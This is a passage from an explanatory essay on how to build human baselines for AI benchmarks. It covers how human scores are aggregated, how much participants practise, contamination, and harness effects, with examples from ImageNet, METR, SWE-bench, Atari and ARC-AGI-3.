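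Small differences in wording also matter. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an expert task as one requiring "up to 10 years of experience", but the report itself gives ten years as the minimum. A task that requires three years of experience would fit the summary's description but not the report's.

Years of experience are an indirect measure of skill. They show how long a person has had to learn, and that the person stayed in the profession, which rules out some people who were bad at it. But the research on deliberate practice described earlier found that accumulated practice accounted for less than 1% of the differences in performance between professionals. A veteran of ten years may have spent them on a narrow set of problems, or may not have done the tested task since the first year.

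The levels seem to rank the tasks sensibly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as succeeding 99% of the time on practitioner tasks and 71.4% on expert tasks. A minister or company director can also understand years of experience without knowing anything about hacking. But completing a task that needs ten years of experience doesn't show that an AI has the abilities of someone with ten years of experience, because a person who has worked in security for a decade can do many things that no single task tests.

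AISI makes a similar point about its own expert tasks, which test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together. It therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI must attack from start to finish. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results on its hardest range to date, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. This is much better evidence that the models can carry out attacks than success on isolated tasks would be, however many years the tasks are labeled with.

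### Mean, median, best person or group

After recruiting people, researchers must decide how to combine their scores. Suppose five experts get 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 questions right on a ten-question test, and an AI gets 6 right.

| Summary of the human scores | Human result | Does the AI's 6 beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | Yes |
| Mean | 5 | Yes |
| 75th percentile (here, the second-best person) | 7 | No |
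| Best individual | 9 | No |
| Questions that at least three of the five got right | 2 to 8 | Depends |
| Questions that at least one person got right | 9 or 10 | No |

The AI can accurately be called both "better than the average expert" and "worse than two of the five experts". If it had averaged 4.5 over several runs, it would have beaten the median but not the mean. With only five experts, the 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 1.4 to 8.6, so the AI's lead of one question could easily be due to chance.

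A group's result depends on whether its members know the same things, which their individual scores don't show. If the stronger experts know everything the weaker ones know, at least three of the five are right on 4 questions. If their knowledge overlaps in the way that most helps the group, at least three are right on 8. The AI beats the first group and loses to the second, even though the five individual scores are the same in both groups.

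Pooling also has a large effect on real tests. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% for average people and 98% for a panel that got credit when at least two participants solved one or more parts of a puzzle. On FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, the Lab's human score of 35% counts the problems solved by any of several teams. The teams had about 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists in total, and worked for four and a half hours with internet access. No individual, and perhaps no single team, reached 35%.

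The mean suits a claim about replacing many workers, since their total output depends on it. The median better describes a typical person, and one participant who gives up early hardly changes it. A high percentile or the best individual is more appropriate for claims of exceptional ability, but the best score tends to rise with the number of people tested. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task as its standard, which may be higher than any one person could reach across all the tasks. A pooled score is a reasonable stand-in for a team, though real teams also lose time to coordination and sometimes talk each other out of the right answer.

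When the concern is misuse, a group's average score can obscure the few people who matter most. If one untrained person in fifty can already carry out a dangerous procedure, that person's result will barely change the mean. McCaslin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the AI's score, because one dangerous answer could do serious harm even if the typical answer is useless. They also want developers to summarize human and AI results in the same way wherever possible. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong high school students, OpenAI's o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000. Comparing the 93% with the mean score of people who each took the exam once would match the AI's selected best against an ordinary human attempt.

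## How much preparation should the human participants get?

A biologist might spend ten minutes working out how to submit an answer, which adds to their recorded time but doesn't reflect their knowledge of biology. Preparation can prevent such delays. It can include familiarization (practice with the test's instructions, interface and format), refreshing partly forgotten skills, or acquiring context, such as getting to know a codebase.

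An AI needs familiarization too, though engineers usually do the work for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first run a new model on a small set of development tasks. They choose the software that connects the model to its tools and fix failures unrelated to its ability, then run the real test on separate tasks. This preparation took two to three weeks of an engineer's time for each of two models in METR's original study. A person who first sees the interface when the clock starts has had less help.

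An AI has much less need than a person to refresh its knowledge, because a model's stored knowledge does not fade between uses. A security specialist, by contrast, may have forgotten how to set up a kind of network connection they last used two years ago. Both need context, though, and an AI that has never seen a codebase is in much the same position as a new contractor unless someone gives it the code, the past discussions and the project's conventions.

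Nearly every human baseline should include familiarization, because few claims about AI concern how quickly people learn a test interface. Whether to include the other two kinds of preparation depends on the claim. Someone who does a job every week has fresh skills and plenty of context, so a test of whether AI can replace that person favors the AI if the baseliners have neither. But an uplift study is about people who lack skill in the subject, so training the novices in it would defeat the study's purpose.

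### ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%. Andrej Karpathy's *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) describes how he tried to find out what a person would score.

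Karpathy first tested colleagues in the Stanford laboratory that organized the contest. Their error rates reached 13% to 15%, even with an interface that cut the list to about 100 categories. He then practiced on 500 images before labeling 1,500 test images. His error rate was 5.1%, lower than GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest's paper, also gives results for a second person, who practiced on only 100 images and then labeled 258. That person's error rate was 12.0%, more than twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images.

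On the 204 images that both people labeled, Karpathy got 11 wrong and the other annotator got 24, so the gap between them was not just due to harder images. Some of it may reflect differences between the two people, but their mistakes suggest that practice mattered a great deal. Overlooking the correct category in the long list caused almost half of the second annotator's errors and about a quarter of Karpathy's, which accounts for roughly 4.7 of the 6.9 percentage points between their error rates. Once someone pointed out the missed category, it was usually an obvious fit, so the annotators could recognize the object but did not know the test well enough.

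Karpathy's most common remaining mistake, at 37% of his errors, was confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog. Telling them apart takes skill in the subject, so learning the list of categories would not have fixed this.

In early 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an AI system with an error rate below 5.1%, which it called the first published case of surpassing humans on this challenge. It cautioned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. If the second annotator had been the standard, GoogLeNet would have surpassed humans the year before. Karpathy responded to the new results by updating his post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." He estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might reduce the error rate to about 3%.

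In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested people much further along the learning curve. Their five labelers, all members of the research team, began training two months before the test, using 3,000 images that were not in it. They got immediate feedback, did extra drills on groups such as terriers and monkeys, and discussed their mistakes. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they could consult this guide and 100 example images per category, whereas Karpathy had 13 per category.

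The labelers scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and three of them beat the best AI model of the time, which scored 95.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Karpathy's, because the labelers got only one guess per image and the researchers accepted any valid label. All five labelers were 3% to 9% better than the AI systems of early 2015, so the original claim of superhuman performance would have failed if the human participants had been this well prepared.

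On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, every labeler scored at least 97.0%, against 95.0% for the best model. Two of the labelers scored below the AI overall because of their results on animals. Two months of training was apparently enough for the objects but not for all the dog breeds. Shankar and colleagues expect longer training to raise human accuracy further.

### Twenty practice examples

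Most baseliners get far less than two months to prepare. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) tested crowdworkers on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE. For each task, the workers read short instructions and answered 20 practice examples, and they could reveal the correct answers. Those who got at least 65% right went on to the real questions. The majority vote of five workers averaged 87.1 across the nine tasks, and the best AI system scored 83.9.

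On one task, deciding whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, the crowdworkers were right 80.4% of the time and the best AI 89.6%. The AI was trained on about 364,000 labeled examples. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT, an older model, on fewer examples, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 82.2% with 5,000 examples and 77.8% with 1,000. The crowdworkers, who had 20 examples, scored between these last two results.

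The humans struggled partly because Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official answers on what counted as "the same". They suggest that people might have picked up the rule from more examples. Those examples would be familiarization, since the workers already knew how to read English. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, however, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. Twenty examples are unlikely to teach crowdworkers what the students learned from years of studying grammar.

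### Reading, remembering and finding the right file

People who haven't been prepared for a software task can spend much of their time on instructions and logistics. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Five minutes of reading would be only about 1% of an eight-hour task, so this mainly inflates the times recorded for short tasks. On METR's shortest tasks, which take seconds, the researchers started the timer only after people had read the general instructions.

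The participants also spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. If refreshing their skills beforehand had eliminated that time, a one-hour attempt would have taken less than 45 minutes. That is probably too large a correction for most purposes, since looking things up is a normal part of professional work. Kwa and colleagues also describe the recordings as a small survey.

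METR had designed these tasks to require little context. The issues from its own code repository, such as the crashing plotting script described earlier, were ordinary staff work. The table shows the four issues for which METR has times from both groups. Maintainers graded the contractors' work on a scale where 1 means ready to use and 0.25 means still in need of minor changes.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's grade |
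|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crashing plotting script | 5 | 81 | 1 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Add comments to ten Python files | 5 | 93 | 0.75 |

The contractors took about 12 times as long on average (geometric mean), though four issues are too few for a precise figure. The smallest gap is misleading because the contractor, who spent 113 minutes, did not fully solve the problem.

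Samuel Albanie, in a comment on METR's paper, attributes the gap mostly to onboarding. The maintainers already knew the codebase, while the contractors had to learn it while being timed. He adds that METR presumably hires people who are good at this kind of work, which would make its maintainers faster regardless of how well they knew the code. The contractors' questions suggest that gaps in general skill also slowed them down. Some asked what DVC (a tool for managing data) was, or needed a reminder of a statistical method. A few hours of reading might have filled these gaps.

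METR gave the same repository work to three AI models from 2024. One task, adding comments, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it. That result fits the contractor's time better, because the models often failed at tasks of about that length but should have found a five-minute task easy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models' success rates were reasonably consistent with contractors' times and that maintainers' times predicted them poorly.

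However, the models and the contractors struggled for different reasons. The models consistently knew the tools but had difficulty with the larger context of a real codebase. The agreement with contractor times may therefore be partly a coincidence, and it could disappear if engineers found a better way to give models that context. Albanie expects this to happen, because he argues that models can take in information much faster than people, but that nobody yet gives them the emails, chat threads and old issues that a new employee sees.

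Missing context can also lower the quality of work that passes a test. A review of the paper by Kwa and colleagues cites a METR follow-up in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed automated tests on another benchmark, SWE-bench. Some of the rejected fixes didn't follow the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or did not really fix the bug.

METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task in its tests as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

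### A few hours with the codebase

The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, are for an experienced engineer who has already had, in OpenAI's words, "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-checked selection of problems from SWE-bench, which collects real issues from 12 public Python projects. According to Epoch AI, annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks would take such an engineer under 15 minutes and 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour.

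The estimates leave out those few hours of familiarization. This is reasonable for an engineer who will fix many issues in the same project, since three hours spread over 30 issues adds only six minutes to each. But an engineer who fixes a single issue spends most of the total time getting familiar with the project.

Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on six of the tasks. Four had estimates under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on them. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that the paper had assigned to tasks in this group. The other two had estimates of one to four hours and took between two and three hours, close to the assigned value of two hours. The estimates were therefore far too low for unprepared people on the easy tasks and about right on the hard ones.

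An error of this kind can make AI progress look faster than it is. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Weak models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so if the human times for those tasks are too short, the weak models' horizons will be too short as well. Stronger models are less affected. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. o1, a stronger model released later, had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled fewer than three times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified. With all the 2024 models included, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

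A rough calculation suggests that the human times could explain much of this difference. If we multiply Claude 3 Opus's horizon on SWE-bench Verified by about 8.4, as the four easy tasks imply, and o1's by about 1.1, as the two hard ones imply, the horizons become 7 and 56 minutes, which are three doublings apart. But this correction is based on six tasks, none of them from the group rated at 15 to 60 minutes, where o1's horizon lies.

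Other explanations are possible. The annotators may have underestimated how long the easy tasks take, even for engineers who knew the code. Some models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* states that scores on the test increasingly reflect how much a model encountered it in training. If newer models had more exposure than older ones, that would also steepen the trend.

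METR's own tasks require less context, so how researchers treat preparation should matter less there, though it still has some effect. In a note on its method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

### When should practice stop?

Most of the studies above ended practice after a fixed amount or once people had reached a certain score. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) did both for a test with 200 image categories, training its annotators on 600 images and then requiring them to identify at least 90% of 200 new ones correctly. The two people whose results it reports scored 79.5% and 76.7% on the much harder test images. A pass mark like this shows that people understand the task, but they may still be improving quickly when they reach it. Researchers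 need evidence that more repetition no longer helps much before they call someone a practiced worker.

One way to get that evidence is to start with practice items in the real interface, until each person can read the instructions and submit an answer without help. The participants then do a series of parallel tasks, meaning different tasks of the same kind and difficulty, with a different random order for each person. Otherwise, better scores on an easy task near the end would look like learning.

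The researchers should set the stopping rule in advance. For example, they could end practice when the average time on the latest three tasks is less than 5% below the average on the previous three. They should publish the times for every attempt, so readers can compare the AI with people at whichever stage of practice suits the claim.

A 5% rule can still end practice too soon. One person in the earlier table starts at 100 minutes, has a floor of 40, and overtakes the 60-minute AI on the 31st attempt. The person's average time falls by 16% from the first three attempts to the next three, then by 7%, then by 4%. The rule would end practice after 12 attempts, when the person still needs 67 minutes, and the researchers would report that the AI is faster than a practiced human. Even a 2% rule would end practice after 21 attempts. Publishing the curve matters more than the exact percentage because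 readers could see that the person was still slowly catching up.

Random variation can also obscure improvement. If a person's times vary by 20% from task to task for reasons unrelated to practice, the difference between two averages of three tasks has a standard error of about 16%, so a real improvement of 5% would be undetectable. With 20 people, the standard error falls to about 4%, so it is better to apply the rule to the group's average and to require that the gain be small twice in a row. Researchers should also publish each person's curve, since some people may still be improving when the average has levelled off.

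Current reporting standards give little attention to preparation. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. Kang and colleagues' audit of image benchmarks recorded 14 details about each benchmark, including recruitment, setting and time limits, but had no separate entry for practice.

### Cost, fatigue and leaked answers

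The main objection to long practice is the expense. At the $200 per task that *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists, 20 people doing one task each would cost $4,000, and 20 people doing 12 tasks each would cost $48,000. With the same five-hour limit per task, each person doing 12 tasks might have to work for 60 hours. METR's human times took 2,529 hours to collect, without any attempt to measure learning. A cheaper option is to measure full curves on a few short tasks and label all other human times as first attempts. Researchers would then not know how much practice would change times on longer tasks.

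Learning a project's context takes even longer. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding a new employee takes from a few weeks to more than a year, so it is more practical to recruit people who already know the project, as METR did by recruiting maintainers. But a project may have only two or three such people, and one of them may have written the code in question.

People also get tired and bored. Karpathy enjoyed only about the first 200 of his images. Someone who has lost interest may stop getting faster, and researchers using a stopping rule would then conclude that learning had ended. Shankar and colleagues spread the labeling, which took a median of 36 hours per person, over 28 days. Researchers can also retest participants after a few days of rest. If the participants are faster, they were probably tired before.

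Payment can make this better or worse. Nangia and Bowman paid an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice phase and $17 for the real one, which gives workers a reason to hurry through practice. *SuperGLUE* (2019) paid an average of $23.75 an hour for both. METR's contractors could earn more by quitting a hard task early and starting another. In a practice study, that incentive would remove many of the slowest attempts and make people look more skilled than they are.

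People need feedback to learn, but feedback on test questions reveals the answers. Nangia and Bowman could not fully prevent workers from changing their practice answers after seeing the correct ones, so they kept the entry requirement low and did not rely on it to select skilled people. Shankar and colleagues had three labelers who had already reviewed the test images, so they made them wait six months and added two labelers who had never seen the images. Both newcomers scored higher than the best AI model, one by only 0.2 percentage points, so memory of the answers can't explain all of the human success. In a series of parallel tasks, researchers can avoid most of this problem by giving full feedback on the practice items and withholding the answers to the measured tasks until everyone has finished.

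## Should the AI's own practice count?

Before a test, an AI has usually had far more training than its human competitors, though of a different kind. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 44 million words a year and need more than 22,000 years to read a trillion. Developers train language models on many trillions. But the person has spent decades seeing, moving and talking, with a brain that evolution had already adapted to the physical world. These kinds of experience have no common unit, so nobody can give a person and an AI the same total amount of experience.

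Researchers can still give people and an AI equal practice on one particular task. They might match hours, attempts or moves, and the choice matters because a computer can play through a game much faster than a person can. Whether they should match practice at all depends on what they want to know. If they want to compare final performance, they can test each side after whatever practice it has had, but to compare speed of learning they have to measure how much practice each side needs to reach a given level. An AI can end up performing much better than a person even if it learns far more slowly.

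### Two hours of practice on Atari games

Video games for the Atari 2600 console were for years a standard test of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards such as points. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind compared its system with a professional games tester, and later studies kept that person's results as their human baseline. They report a human-normalized score:

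human-normalized score = 100% × (AI's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

Random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the tester 4,200 and an AI 6,200, the AI scores 150%.

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind's tester practiced each game for two hours. DeepMind then averaged the tester's scores over the next 20 or so rounds to set a human baseline. Two hours is enough to get past a beginner's mistakes, but dedicated players practice for much longer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that researchers claimed superhuman performance when an AI beat this baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. It argues that they should use human world records instead.

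*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) converted human world records to the human-normalized scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known AI from 2017, had a median of 200%. On a game with a record of 4,400%, an AI at 200% has covered less than 5% of the distance from random play to the record.

Record holders, like champions, are the right standard only for the claim that an AI exceeds all people. A record is the best of many attempts, while an AI's score is usually an average. Comparing an AI with record holders also doesn't correct for the AI's own practice. DDQN, an improved version of DeepMind's system that Tsividis and colleagues examined, had played each game for the equivalent of 920 hours, while the tester had played each for two hours.

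Tsividis and colleagues measured how quickly people learn the same games. They recruited 127 online workers, assigned each to one of four games that the person had never played, and told them only which keys to use. The workers played for at least 15 minutes. Within the first minute they were doing better than random play, and within a few minutes they had passed the level that DDQN reached after 115 hours. On two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, they also passed its level after 920 hours. (The researchers had picked these two because people were known to beat the AI on them, and the other two because the AI was known to win.)

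On three of the four games, people reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. This result is weaker than it sounds because the learning curves plot each person's highest score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over many games. One lucky game could put a participant level with the tester, but it could not explain the much larger difference between a few minutes and 115 hours.

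Part of that difference comes from what people knew before they started. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could already see, while DDQN had to learn to see from scratch. In another video game experiment, people normally took about two minutes to finish, but they took over 20 when researchers removed visual cues that players rely on, such as objects being recognizable as objects. An AI that learned from scratch did equally well on both versions.

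Reading about a game or watching someone play it can also replace practice. People without such help averaged 356 points in their first game of Frostbite and needed about five minutes of play to reach roughly 1,000. In their first game, those who had read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched less than a minute and a half of video of someone else playing averaged 1,144. A language model's training data may include a game's manual, so an evaluator who counts only hours of play could miss much of the model's preparation.

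In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a limit, now called Atari 100k, that gives the AI about as much play as the tester had. The AI gets 100,000 decisions per game, or about 1.9 hours of play, since each decision normally lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames a second. By 2021 an AI called EfficientZero had passed the tester's level on the median game under this limit. Earlier systems had needed hundreds of hours to play as well. But the limit applies only to play, so an AI can still go over each recorded moment many times between moves, which a person cannot do.

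### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent attempt to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn. It consists of 135 small puzzle games on a colored grid, and players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reports testing 486 members of the public on candidate games at a center in San Francisco. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game solved. Ten people tried each game once, with no instructions and at most 30 minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten completed.

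Each game was new to every participant, but they got through about nine games per session, so by the last one they had practiced with the grid and controls on about eight others. In the terms used earlier, they had gained familiarization without practicing the task itself.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent exploring. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The AI's score is the ratio of the baseline to its number of actions, squared. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Thinking does not lower the score, because only actions that affect the game count.

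In the spring of 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%, and the foundation contrasted this with humans, who could solve 100% of the games. Forum commenter momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", because humans get 100% by definition and only two of the ten testers need to solve a game. The objection is partly right. A person who completes every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%, and a person who gives up on the first level would score nothing, so the average participant must have scored well below 100%. The foundation's claim that people can solve every game at first sight is still true, but it describes what some people can do, and the 0.5% did not measure how far AI was behind a typical person.

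In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its human data as evidence that artificial general intelligence had not arrived. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC Prize's own measure, the AI was learning these games more efficiently than people. It also cost much more, about $340 per game compared with roughly $13 in basic pay for each human attempt.

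By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But scores vary widely with the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, so the model can keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The GPT-6.2 and Gemini figures in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

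| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and its extra reasoning switched off.

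OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and summarize older material. The standard harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings kept the comparison between companies fair.

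Both have a point. A shared interface is reasonable for ranking models against each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Nobody would count that as extra practice.

### Performance and competence

Losing one's train of thought after every move lowers a player's score without showing that the player is bad at puzzles. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a given test (its performance). The distinction comes from linguistics and has long helped psychologists study minds that can't take the same tests as adults. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support, as if surprised. They seem to know that things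 fall, so when they drop their toys, the cause seems to be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

Firestone argues that researchers should look for such obstacles on both sides before concluding that people and machines differ, and describes three ways to do so. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an AI mistake a cat for a dog. When one team made the AI view pictures through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool it became large enough to make the cat look doglike to people too.

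Researchers can also give people a machine's limitation. Some AI systems gave meaningless patterns the seemingly bizarre labels of familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but people who had to choose from the same list of labels agreed with the AI more often than chance would predict. When neither adjustment makes sense, researchers can give each side a different version of the task. One study found that as the visible patch of a picture shrinks, people's recognition of the object drops suddenly, while an AI's declines gradually. That study used patches chosen to suit human vision. When researchers chose patches to suit the AI, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

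A skeptic could object that this makes any failure excusable, since a machine's defenders can always suggest another obstacle. Firestone answers that some differences remain after the adjustments. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to one, but it never learned grammar. Nine image-recognition systems remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on the problem. Such cases answer the objection only if researchers decide in advance which obstacles they will remove, because otherwise they may keep adjusting the test until they get the result they expected.

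Practice can be one of these obstacles, as Andrew Lampinen showed in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024). Earlier research had tested people and language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the girl near the cars likes bark." The verb "likes" has to agree with "girl", although "cars" is closer. People handled such sentences more reliably than the models, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

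Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt before the test, with much less content than the human training. The models then consistently did better than the people had, and could handle sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first. The original study had therefore compared people partway along their learning curve with models at the start of theirs. Lampinen matched the kind of preparation but not the amount, since nobody knows how many pages of text equal an hour of human training. Even so, a model that succeeds after a short prompt must already have had most of the ability.

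The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that such mistakes tend to favor humans. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner observes that critics examine an AI's results skeptically but rarely examine how researchers chose and scored the humans. The early contrast between 0.5% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 fits this description. The Atari scores are a counterexample, since a modest human baseline made the AI look better than it was.

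### What counts as practice for an AI?

Elicitation is the effort spent getting the best performance from an AI or a person during a test. For an AI, it includes several things that resemble human preparation but don't match it exactly.

| What happens to the AI | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|
| Instructions and a few examples in the prompt | Familiarization |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on similar tasks | A course of training |
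| Engineers design a harness around known tasks | A coach who has studied past tests |
| The test questions appear in the training data | Seeing the exam in advance |

Fine-tuning and harness design can improve an AI's results on one kind of task without improving it on others. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the ARC-AGI-3 games and then tried the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Because some of the skill on the first game came from the researchers, the foundation excludes specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard. It compares a suitable AI to a person who walks into the testing center for the first time.

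A separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts them. In July a system called Tycho, in which an AI model can delegate building a testable model of each game, scored 100% there on the 25 public games. That score is weak evidence of learning speed, because anyone can study those games beforehand. The foundation released its own program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

Some systems combine preparation with learning during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. While playing, it saved notes on confirmed rules and rejected ideas, along with reusable programs, in files it could consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one submission also used a version improved by reinforcement learning. To give a person the same practice, an evaluator would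 have to decide whether to count only the use of these files or the earlier training too.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colors, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had seen such puzzles in training, though not that it had seen the answers. A developer can also train a model on millions of similar generated puzzles, giving it heavy practice without using any test questions. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to nearly 100% may include some practice of this kind, since the public games had been available for months, but the scores can't show how much.

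### When only the final ability matters

There is a good case for ignoring how an AI acquired an ability when assessing risk. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, the danger is the same whether it needed one example or ten million. The developer also has to train the model only once for every copy to have the skill, whereas each new human specialist has to spend years learning it. Even *ARC-AGI-3*, which defines intelligence as learning efficiency, accepts that better harnesses are economically valuable whether or not they bring AI closer to general intelligence.

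On this view, safety evaluators should give the AI a great deal of practice. They should write good prompts, build a suitable harness and fine-tune the model if a likely attacker could. Anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, while users of a closed model can do only what its owner permits. Too little effort would make the model look safer than it is. An evaluator who tried GPT-6 Astra only with the standard harness would record 62.7% for a model that could score 99.9%.

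Leaked answers are an exception, because a model that has memorized a test can get a high score without being able to do anything dangerous. Leakage therefore makes the score a poor measure of final ability as well as of learning speed.

Speed of learning can also matter for risk. A cyberattacker may encounter a network unlike any in the training data, and a laboratory procedure may fail for a reason no manual describes. A model that does well only on tasks it has practiced would be much less useful in these cases than one that can work out an unfamiliar system in a few attempts. Evaluators can test for this by including some tasks unlike anything available for training and recording how many attempts the model needs.

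A claim that an AI could replace an experienced worker in a stable job is about final performance, so the AI's 920 hours of practice are no more of an objection than the worker's ten years. The same applies to a claim that an AI gives novices a particular dangerous skill. A claim that an AI could take over an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee is about speed of learning, so evaluators need to count its practice on similar work. The broadest claims, that an AI is as intelligent as a person or can learn whatever a person can, need the same kind of evidence from many unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 provides some, but only from small puzzle games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize itself does not regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

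## What happens when both sides get the same limited time?

People get better with practice from one attempt to the next. Results also improve with time within a single attempt, usually at different rates for people and AI systems. Suppose a person and an AI each try to speed up a slow program, and a grader can score their work out of 100 at any moment.

| Hours of work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
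| AI's score | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Person's score | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

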